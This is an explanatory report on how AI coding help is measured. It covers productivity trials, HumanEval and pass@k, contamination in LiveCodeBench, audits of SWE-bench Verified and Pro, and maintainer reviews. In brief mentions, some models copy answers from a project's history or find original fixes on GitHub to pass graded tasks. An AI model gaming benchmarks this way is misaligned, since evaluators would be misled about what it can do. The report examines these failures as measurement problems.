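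Taken at face value, the change from 19% more time to 18% less is larger than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.02). However, only ten of the original 16 developers took part again, and those most attached to AI had the most reason to decline. A fairer comparison would use the same ten people's results from both trials. Partly from talking to participants, METR (2026) thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

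The main reason is that so many developers and tasks were missing. A growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and this made one participant from the first trial feel torn about returning. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the reluctance. Many of those who did take part withheld tasks, and some left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to work without AI.

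A trial can miss most of AI's benefit if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI, and that AI cuts the time for seven of them by 5% and for the other three by 80%. The total time for all ten falls from 20 hours to 14.5, a reduction of about 28%. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured reduction is only 5%. METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, which would limit the error, but it expects the problem to grow as developers' expectations of AI rise.

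Adding the missing tasks would not necessarily give the right answer, though. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, a time reduction of 90%. But the developer might never have thought the work worth twenty hours, and in that case AI did not save anyone eighteen hours. METR calls work a "Cadillac task" when people do it only because AI has made it quick, and its value is much lower than the time saving suggests.

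The real tasks that developers list for an experiment are therefore a biased sample of their work. Developers who list what they would do without AI leave out work that AI makes worthwhile, while those who list what they would do with AI include work they would otherwise skip. METR suspects that the lists in both of its trials fell somewhere in between. Random assignment can't correct this bias because it happens after the tasks are listed. Researchers can assign a fixed task instead, but they then have to decide what counts as typical work.

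Another problem was measuring how long a task took when developers ran several agents at once. Suppose a developer spends five minutes instructing an agent, works on another task for 45 minutes while it runs, and then reviews the result for ten minutes. The first task takes 15 minutes of the developer's time but an hour from start to finish. If it would have taken 50 minutes by hand, AI either cut the time by 70% or lengthened it by 20%, depending on which figure the developer records. Participants told METR that such times were difficult to report.

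This way of working was rare in the first trial. Denicola worked on one task at a time in March and April 2025, when Claude Code was still a preview, but would now write detailed instructions for all nine AI tasks and run them in parallel. It would then matter much less if an agent took half an hour to find the right file, because the developer would be reviewing another agent's code in the meantime. The total time for all nine tasks would still be easy to measure, but the trial's method needs a separate time for each.

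### Alternatives to the abandoned design

METR listed six alternatives in February 2026. One was to run shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps at higher pay, so that more people would accept tasks without AI. Another was to randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person could use AI for all of their tasks or none. Participants would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part. The estimate would also be less precise, because researchers could no longer compare the same person's work with and without AI.

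Questionnaires, records of AI use and tests of agents working alone don't require anyone to give up AI, so they don't directly measure what a person would have achieved without it. METR published work of all three kinds in 2026, including the survey already described. METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff who used Claude Code in January 2026, and estimated that their tasks with it would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without it. METR treats this as a loose upper limit on the real gain, since people tend to give an agent the tasks it does best. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on tests of models working alone and say that the models' abilities are also getting harder to measure.

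METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers a whole company. A small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the analysis. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The assessment also concerns how fast models improve, which depends on much more than how quickly programmers finish their tasks.

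The remaining alternative was to return to fixed tasks, which METR has tried in a pilot. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November, all participants had the same task of speeding up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work, not counting the time the agents spent running.

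In the pilot, METR measured how long the Fable 5 group took to match what the Opus 4.6 group had achieved after eight hours. It did not time people until they finished, because a script can nearly always be made a little faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours, which is 45% less time, or 1.8 times the speed. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers gave for refusing tasks or not joining the earlier trial. But the result shows only how much faster people work with one model than with another. To estimate the speedup over unaided work, METR would have to multiply this figure by the speedup from Opus 4.6 on the same task, and measuring that would again require people to work without AI.

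## Automated benchmarks made of short problems

A benchmark tests the model alone, so it avoids METR's difficulty in getting volunteers to give up AI and submit all their tasks. The oldest and cheapest coding benchmarks consist of short problems like the ones ANZ gave its engineers. They measure how often a model's code is correct, and buyers and researchers often use the score to estimate how much the model would help a programmer.

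### HumanEval and its grader

OpenAI built HumanEval in 2021 to test Codex, the model behind the first version of GitHub Copilot. The benchmark, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), has 164 Python problems. Each gives the name and inputs of a function and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. In one problem, the function must add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. The description includes an example, [5, 8, 7, 1], for which the answer is 12 because positions are counted from zero. The grader runs the model's code in a sealed environment, in case it does damage, on tests kept out of the prompt. Problems have 7.7 tests on average, and the model gets credit for a problem only if its code passes all of that problem's tests.

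Before this, researchers mostly graded generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often matched the reference more closely than correct ones did, because the same function can be written in many ways and a single wrong character can break it.

Tests can miss errors, though. Other researchers later found that HumanEval had too few tests and some ambiguous descriptions, and they released HumanEval+, a version with more tests. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that some scores dropped by up to 8% on the new version, so the original tests had been accepting some incorrect code.

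### One attempt or many

Codex solved 28.8% of the problems when it had one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had a hundred and any one of them could count. These figures are called pass@1 and pass@100. To estimate pass@k, researchers generate n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that a random selection of k answers includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

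C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain only wrong answers. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose a model gets 3 out of 10 answers right. For k = 1, 7/10 of the possible selections contain only wrong answers, so pass@1 is 30%. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible selections contain only wrong answers, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. Because 30% is only an estimate from ten answers, treating it as the model's exact success rate gives a pass@5 that is too low on average. Here that simpler calculation, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 83%. Chen and colleagues therefore used the formula based on selections, with 200 answers per problem.

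Pass@1 is much closer than pass@5 to the everyday experience of using code completion, because the editor shows one suggestion and the programmer has to decide whether it is right. Pass@5 assumes that someone who already knows the tests picks the correct answer out of five. Without tests, the programmer would have to read five versions of the function, which could take longer than writing it.

Most of the gain from extra attempts depends on having the tests. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. When it generated a hundred answers and submitted the one to which it gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%. When the tests were used to choose among the hundred, it solved 77.5%. A coding agent that can run a project's tests and try again gets some of this benefit if the tests cover the fault. The existing tests all passed despite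 the double bookings described earlier.

The average also doesn't show how a model's successes are spread across problems. A model that solves every problem three times in ten has a pass@1 of 30%, and so does one that always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest. With five attempts, the first reaches about 83% and the second stays at 30%, so retrying helps only with the first. Codex fell between these extremes, with chances of success of 90%, 17% and 0.5% on three sample problems that Chen and colleagues printed.

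### Problems the model has already seen

Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, where more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the contest website Codeforces. They then published HumanEval on GitHub, so later models could train on it.

LiveCodeBench deals with contamination by using new problems. Jain and colleagues collected them from contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and recorded when each was published. The 2024 version had 511 problems, published between May 2023 and May 2024. A fair score for a model counts only problems published after its training data ends, so the model can't have seen those exact problems.

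The dates also help to reveal contamination. A DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none of those from September, when the company's models came out. GPT-4o's score fell on problems published after its stated cutoff in November 2023. GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 models did about as well on the later problems as on the earlier ones, which suggests that harder autumn contests didn't cause the drops. The drops also occurred mainly on LeetCode problems, while scores on problems from other sites stayed fairly steady. Both facts would be explained if the models whose scores fell had been trained on LeetCode solutions.

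A model can still have an advantage on new problems, because a contest problem can closely resemble an older one. It can also become very good at this kind of problem without having seen the test. In September 2026, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* how they trained a small Nvidia model on contest problems, after removing those used in their tests. The model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest problems, rose from 17.6% to 71.6%.

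That is a real improvement at contest problems, and contamination probably contributed little to it. But a company that took the score as a measure of general programming ability would be misled. The two other tests on which Ficek and colleagues report gains also use contest problems, so the results don't show whether the training made the model better at application work.

### Contest results

Three years ago, contest problems were too hard to be very useful for comparing models. GPT-4's 2023 Codeforces rating put it in the bottom 5% of contestants, and Jain and colleagues left out the hardest problems because nearly every model would have scored zero on them. By the summer of 2026, AI systems were beating the best human contestants.

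| Contest | AI system | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), 2024 | OpenAI | 49th percentile | – |
| IOI, 2025 | OpenAI | Behind 5 of 330 contestants | – |
| International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) finals, September 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | 11 of 12 |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals, algorithm division, July 2026 | OpenAI | 5 of 5 problems, 8,300 points | 4,300 points |
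| IOI, August 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron, trained for contests | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 |

At the ICPC finals, OpenAI's system had the same problems and the same five hours as the students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). GPT-5 solved eleven of the problems, and an experimental model solved the remaining one on its ninth submission.

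OpenAI sponsored the AtCoder event, where its system ran without internet access. The system solved three problems quickly but needed about three hours for the fourth. None of the twelve human finalists solved more than three of the five problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), an OpenAI researcher said the company's system could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

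These results come from many attempts with feedback from a grader, so they resemble pass@k more than pass@1. Ficek and colleagues report both kinds of result for the 2025 IOI problems. With one program per problem, their larger model scored 304 points out of 600, below the 438 needed for a gold medal. It scored 502 when it worked in five rounds. In each round it wrote up to 200 programs, submitted ten, and used the scores to write the next batch. Human contestants may also submit up to 50 programs per problem, so the comparison with them is fair. But few programmers at work have a grader that can score repeated attempts at a new feature.

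Success in contests also carried over poorly to a longer, more open-ended task, at least in 2025. In *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?*, Danassis and Goel (2025) used a course assignment in which each program runs a delivery company, bidding against rivals for parcels and planning its vans' routes. They entered 40 programs written by models, including GPT-5, in tournaments against 12 written by students in 2020 and five simple ones written by the course's laboratory. Students' programs always took the top five places, and 33 of the 40 model-written programs lost to simple ones. When the researchers asked the best-performing model to improve the winning student's program, the program fell to tenth place.

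The students had two or three weeks for the assignment, and the ICPC system used far more computing power per answer than an ordinary user's prompt gets, so the two results don't compare the same model under the same conditions. The models are also out of date. At AtCoder in July 2026, OpenAI's system also won the division for open-ended optimisation, where Przemysław Dębiak had narrowly beaten its predecessor a year before. Dębiak guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the new system's score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

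### When nearly every model passes

A problem helps to compare two models only if at least one of them sometimes fails it. If one model solves 156 of HumanEval's 164 problems (95%) and another solves 159 (97%), the difference of three problems could easily be luck, and some of the remaining failures may be due to ambiguous descriptions. A third model that is far more capable than either could solve at most five more problems than the better of the two.

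Developers can still use a test that the leading models have nearly solved to check whether an update has damaged a model, or whether a small, cheap model is good enough for simple functions. Researchers can also make the test hard enough to measure progress again by allowing only one attempt. Ficek and colleagues tested ten models this way on the 2025 ICPC problems, and none solved more than 70% on average, although OpenAI's system had solved all twelve problems a year earlier under different conditions.

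### Do people work faster with higher-scoring models?

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen et al., 2024) tested this directly by giving programmers models with different benchmark scores. The weakest were Meta's CodeLlama-7b models, followed by the larger CodeLlama-34b and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each came in two versions, one for completing code in the editor and one for chat. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of these six assistants or to no AI. They added a GPT-4o chat group after that model came out, so assignment to that group was not random.

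The analysis covered 243 people, 80% of them computer science students. Most groups had about 25 to 35 people. Participants had 35 minutes to solve as many problems as they could in a web-based editor, without searching the web. The 17 problems included algorithmic challenges, mostly from HumanEval, as well as tables to rearrange and existing code to extend. The assistants had no access to the problem unless the participant typed it in. Mozannar and colleagues made sure no model could solve every problem by itself.

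People without AI took an average of 400 seconds per problem. Those with the stronger models were faster, but only the result for GPT-3.5 was statistically significant:

| Model, from lowest to highest benchmark score | Change in mean time per problem | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds (+3%) | – |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds (−16%) | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds (−20%) | 0.04 |
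| GPT-4o, chat only | −60 seconds (−15%) | 0.10 |

People worked faster with higher-scoring models up to GPT-3.5, but beyond that the gains seemed to stop. The number of problems people completed did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are not proportional to productivity gains for the people using the models. Among the chat models, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% better than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, and people using it took 22.8% less time. GPT-3.5 scored 85% better than CodeLlama-34b, but people using it took only 8.3% less time. This suggests that beyond a certain point, benchmark gains may bring little practical benefit.

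The evidence for that is weaker than the two percentages suggest. The 95% confidence interval for the first saving runs from 3% to 39%, and the interval for the second runs from a 25% saving to an 11% increase. A rough test of the difference between the two gives a p-value of about 0.35, so the benefit may not have levelled off. The experiment provides much stronger evidence for the direction of the relationship, at least between the weakest model and the others, than for its shape.

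Across all models combined in the study by Mozannar and colleagues, AI reduced the time spent on table problems by 26.3% and on existing code by 17.1%, but increased the time spent on algorithmic challenges by 11.4%. Mozannar and colleagues call the evidence for the savings only suggestive. The results still conflict with the common assumption that short algorithmic problems make AI look better than it is, and with the 42% time saving that ANZ found on short Python problems in 2023.

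The choice of problems probably explains part of the contrast. Because GPT-3.5 could solve most HumanEval problems, the researchers included some that it could not. The average also includes CodeLlama-7b, a weaker model than any a bank would have bought. Participants also had to spend time explaining each problem to the assistant.

Instead of measuring speed, companies often count how many of an assistant's suggestions programmers accept, but this was a worse guide to speed than the benchmark. Participants accepted 5% of the suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and 9% of those from CodeLlama-7b, although only the larger model appeared to save time.

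### What short problems are good for

Short problems let researchers compare models on a scale no experiment with people could match. In their main comparison, Jain and colleagues tested 52 models on 349 problems, with ten answers per problem from each model, or about 180,000 programs in total. Ficek and colleagues averaged their final contest scores over 1,000 runs. RealHumanEval used 243 people to compare seven models and still found no clear difference between most of them. Anyone with the same model and tests can also repeat a benchmark and get nearly the same score, while repeating an experiment with a second group of thirty students might give a quite different average.

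If only the ranking of models matters, a cheap test is enough as long as it puts them in the same order as an expensive one. Contest tests rank models in fairly similar orders. Ficek and colleagues report scores for ten models on IOI 2025, ICPC 2025 and LiveCodeBench Pro. The rank correlation between each pair of these tests is between 0.84 and 0.92. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests put the models in exactly the same order, and a value of about 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

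But the agreement comes mostly from the large gap between strong and weak models. The same six models rank highest on all three tests, and among those six, the correlations range from 0.31 to 0.77. DeepSeek-V4-Flash beats Nvidia's small contest model by 15 points on the ICPC problems but loses to it by two points on LiveCodeBench Pro. A buyer could use any of the three tests to rule out the weaker models, but would need other evidence to choose among the best.

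Jain and colleagues found similar agreement in 2024 when they used contest problems to test other skills, such as repairing faulty programs or predicting a program's output. Models' scores on any two of these skills correlated above 0.88. The highest correlation, 0.98 between writing and repairing code, is partly a result of the scoring method, because the repair score also counts problems the model solved on its first attempt. The 0.89 correlation between writing code and predicting its output is better evidence that short problems measure something general.

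Agreement was weaker between HumanEval+ and the easy problems in LiveCodeBench, with a correlation of 0.72. Models from the large companies scored about the same on both, but many open models with extra training did well only on HumanEval+. One small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% there and 26.3% on LiveCodeBench. Jain and colleagues suspect that the extra training fitted these models to HumanEval-style problems. A benchmark can therefore become less useful for ranking models once developers start to train for it.

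Even a perfect ranking would not show how much time a model saves. Suppose a programmer spends h minutes writing a prompt and checking the answer, the answer is right with probability p, and after a wrong answer the programmer does the task by hand in the usual T minutes. The expected time is then

h + (1 − p) × T

| Chance that the answer is right | 6-minute problem, h = 3 | 60-minute task, h = 10 |
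|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.6 minutes (+10%) | 46 minutes (−23%) |
| 60% | 5.4 minutes (−10%) | 34 minutes (−43%) |
| 80% | 4.2 minutes (−30%) | 22 minutes (−63%) |
| 100% | 3 minutes (−50%) | 10 minutes (−83%) |

Better models save more time in both columns, so the models rank in the same order in each. The size of the saving depends on h and T, which a benchmark doesn't measure. At 40%, the assistant slows people down on the short problem but would still save almost a quarter of the time on the longer task. The assistants in RealHumanEval similarly slowed people down on algorithmic challenges.

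The two columns are comparable only if the model is equally likely to succeed at both tasks. A model that solves 80% of six-minute problems may solve a much smaller share of hour-long tasks in a large codebase. Measuring that share requires problems from real repositories, such as those in SWE-bench.

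## Automated benchmarks made from real code repositories

Open-source projects keep public records of reported problems and the changes that fixed them, which researchers can turn into tests. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks built this way from twelve popular Python projects. SWE-bench and its successors became the usual measure of coding agents, until audits in 2026 found unfair grading in many of the tasks.

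### From an old issue to a graded task

One SWE-bench task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Somebody had opened an issue (a bug report or request on a project's public page) because Django's login code queried the database even when it had no username to look up. The fix added two lines that end the search early if the username or password is missing.

The model receives the text of the issue and the codebase as it stood just before the fix, but not the fix or the tests. It has to produce a patch, a file listing which lines to remove and add. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. "Fail-to-pass" tests failed on the old code and passed after the developers' own fix, so they check that the problem is gone. Regression tests passed before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if all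 the tests pass. In the double-booking example, the new test that sends two requests at once would be fail-to-pass, and the existing booking tests would be regression tests.

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, then ran the tests to confirm that at least one went from failing to passing. About 2.5% of the pull requests remained. This method takes little effort because nobody has to invent a problem or write a test, but it leaves out work that lacks a written report or a test.

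The average issue is 195 words long, and the average codebase has 438,000 lines. The developers' fixes changed 32.8 lines in 1.7 files on average. One fix changed 5,888 lines, so the typical fix is smaller than the average.

In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. It couldn't explore the code as an agent does, so a simple text search chose files for it, and the search often missed every file that needed changing. But models of that generation mostly failed at the repair itself. When the researchers gave Claude 2 the right files, it still resolved only 4.8% of the tasks, and 5.9% when they also hid most of the irrelevant code in those files.

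### SWE-bench Verified

Models sometimes failed tasks because the tests checked details that the issue had not mentioned, or because of the computer the tests ran on. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tried to fix this in 2024. It had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three software engineers and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

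Most of the 500 are small repairs. The reviewers estimated how long an engineer who knew the codebase would need for each, and Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, compared these estimates with the size of the original fixes:

| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
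| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | – |

The estimates may be too low. METR had engineers do four tasks from the shortest category, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though it is unclear how well the engineers knew the code. Brand and Denain also report that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes and 9% are feature requests. Nearly half of the tasks come from Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

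The reviewers removed issues that people would interpret in different ways. This made the grading fairer but the tasks less typical, because programmers often deal with such issues. Verified therefore measures how well a model makes small, clearly described repairs in well-known Python projects.

The score also depends on the harness around the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% with one harness and 70.2% with a customised one, so a difference of a few points between two companies' models may come from the harness alone.

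### Why OpenAI abandoned Verified

By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

The most common fault was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code. The task's tests import a function called get_annotation, but the issue doesn't mention that name, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Other tests covered more than the issue described. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover all three bugs that the original pull request fixed.

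Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, compared with the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that o3 usually solved.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line fix for the Django login issue when given part of one sentence from the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code in another task word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a third when shown little more than its identification number. OpenAI had given GPT-5 the answers and had it question the other models for up to fifteen turns, while another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. These results show that the models had seen some of the fixes, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

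Contamination matters more when the tests are faulty. Another Django task requires a parameter called edit_only, which isn't mentioned in the issue. GPT-5.2 solved it, and its written reasoning included the fact that Django added such a parameter around version 4.1. A better programmer who had never read about that version would probably have failed. In all, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

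### SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro* to provide larger tasks and reduce contamination. They noted that 161 of the 500 tasks in Verified need changes to only one or two lines. They excluded the smallest edits, and the reference solutions in Pro average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Of the tasks, 731 are public, 858 are held back to check later for overfitting, and 276 come from private code that the researchers bought from startups. The public code has copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source. The researchers expected AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons.

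To make the tests fairer, people added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names used in the tests. In one task, the assistant has to make Open Library, an online catalogue of books, fall back on Google Books when other sources lack a book's details. The requirements include the name of the function to write, the file to put it in, and what to do if Google returns more than one book.

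Few programmers get such detailed instructions. Limited to $2 per task, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the added detail and 8.4% without it. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternative solutions. Some of it may also reflect real uncertainty about what the project required, and the experiment can't separate the two. Like a full specification in an experiment, the added detail makes the grading fairer but means the model doesn't have to work out what to build.

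Models did worse on the startups' private code, where GPT-5 solved 15.7% of the tasks. The comparable public score is either 25.9% or 41.8%, depending on whether the private runs had the same spending limit, which Deng and colleagues do not specify. A drop would be expected if familiarity with public projects helps a model, but the private tasks may also be harder. A company with its own private codebase still has reason to expect less than the public score.

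### The second audit

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published after mid-June 2026, reports that scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise came from a change in conditions, because the 23.3% was GPT-5's score at medium effort with the $2 limit. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% with the limit and 41.8% without it. The original paper's best score without the limit was 43.6%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a fairer estimate of the rise is about 37 points instead of 57.

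For the audit, software flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Coding agents investigated each of them, and a researcher who made the final decision judged 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the public set, to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this second review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. The audit sorted the faults into four kinds, which affect the score in different directions:

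| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests insist on a detail of the code that the task doesn't mention | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check behaviour that the task leaves out and that nobody could reasonably infer | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests barely check the requested feature, so an incomplete solution passes | Too high |
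| Misleading prompt | The task points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Too low |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading prompt. A task from Open Library specifies a single space, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

OpenAI does not report how many broken tasks the leading models passed, but its figures imply a minimum. A score of 80.3% means 587 passes. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, only 482 are sound, which raises the minimum to 105. Any score above about 70% must therefore include passes on broken tasks.

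Low-coverage tests can explain some of these passes, but the agents judged them the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks (about 30), and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69). In the other cases, the model presumably guessed the hidden requirement, remembered it or found it somewhere. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had already dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models had copied the answer from the project's own history.

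Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on Verified in June 2026, according to a table in R&D World (2026), so it failed 25 tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 57 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had judged flawed.

OpenAI had an interest in criticising Pro, on which its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6%, against 80.3% for Anthropic's fifth generation of Claude models. Datacurve, whose audit found that Pro's graders wrongly passed 8% of solutions and wrongly failed 25%, makes a competing benchmark. Still, the faults are specific, and anyone can check the public tasks. The faults also weaken comparisons that rely on Pro scores. Hua found that Fable 5's 10.8-point lead over Opus 4.8 had little visible effect on merged pull requests. That lead is much smaller than the share of broken tasks, so some of it may not reflect better programming.

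### Would a maintainer merge the change?

Even a fair set of tests checks only how the code behaves, but the maintainers who decide what goes into an open-source project also judge its style and structure. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would accept changes that had passed the automated grader.

Four maintainers from three projects in Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automated grader had passed 265 of the changes and failed 31. For its main result, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the grader, and it included the 31 failed changes to check this. The maintainers found that the grader had wrongly rejected a valid solution for only one of 27 issues.

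The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human-written fixes, without being told whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had merged all of them years before. Reviewers clearly disagree with each other or change their minds, so METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%, meaning that they accepted its changes half as often as the human fixes.

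After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average about 24 percentage points below the automated grader's, compared with about 35 points without it. The published figures imply that maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, a little over half the rate for human fixes.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally strict with AI-written and human-written code, and it relies on only 47 human fixes. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its results. Using those endpoints instead of 68% would make the gap roughly 18 or 30 points. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the old fixes, which would make the human rate too high and the gap too large. But METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

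The maintainers rejected changes mainly because the code was badly written or ignored the project's standards, broke something else, or did not properly solve the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes more often had faults in their core behaviour even though they passed the tests. More of Claude Opus 4's failures were only matters of code quality, and this was also where Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Claude models.

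Maintainers' strictness about style can't explain the whole gap. METR also applied a looser standard, counting a change as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of what the automated grader gave them.

METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent submitted one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the change. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. The study doesn't show how many changes would have been merged after a round of review, or how much of a maintainer's time that would have taken. It is also unclear whether newer models are closing the gap. Maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the grader's, but the difference largely disappeared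 when METR included only models that led the field at their release.

METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 had reported worse results on larger tasks. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two of the repositories in its first productivity trial. The tasks had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours, and the human solutions averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts, excluding several in which it had found the original solution on GitHub. METR's staff reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and considered none ready to merge.

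Only four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems or similar faults. One didn't implement the core of the task correctly. This looks much worse than the result of the March study, but the standard was also stricter. Missing tests counted against the agent, and there was no comparison with human fixes. The sample was also small. If maintainers would accept 37% of such changes, as in the March study, there would still be a 16% chance that they would accept none of the four.

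METR estimated that making the 15 attempts acceptable would take an average of 42 minutes each, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. The 42-minute average would be about 46% less than the 1.3 hours for doing the work by hand. Yet when developers in METR's trial used models of the same generation, their tasks took 19% longer. METR calls its repair times very rough. The people who estimated them could compare the agent's work with a finished human solution, while a developer at work has to find the faults without one.

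Both studies used real issues from codebases, but in both, the tests passed many changes that a reviewer would have sent back. A Verified score of 60% therefore does not mean that a maintainer could give an AI assistant a project's issues and merge 60% of the results.

### Which benchmarks replaced them

In June 2026 Anthropic still reported scores on SWE-bench Verified and Pro. By September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra (InfoQ, 2026), the main coding results came from other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists DeepSWE, FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench and a set of internal database tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November, lists FrontierCode and FrontierSWE. Neither includes a version of SWE-bench.

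FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge the change. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers of 36 open-source projects write 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, whereas SWE-bench's makers collected their tasks automatically. FrontierCode's prompts are about a third as long as SWE-bench Pro's, but include the project's guidelines on tests and style.

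Hidden tests check whether the change works. If the agent's solution uses different names from the reference, a language model can adapt the tests to those names, which avoids the fault in the pylint task. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, since a test that passes on broken code doesn't detect the fault. Other checks limit which files the agent may touch and how much it may change. A language model also reviews the code against the maintainer's written criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", and a change that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise, the score depends on how many of the weighted criteria the change meets.

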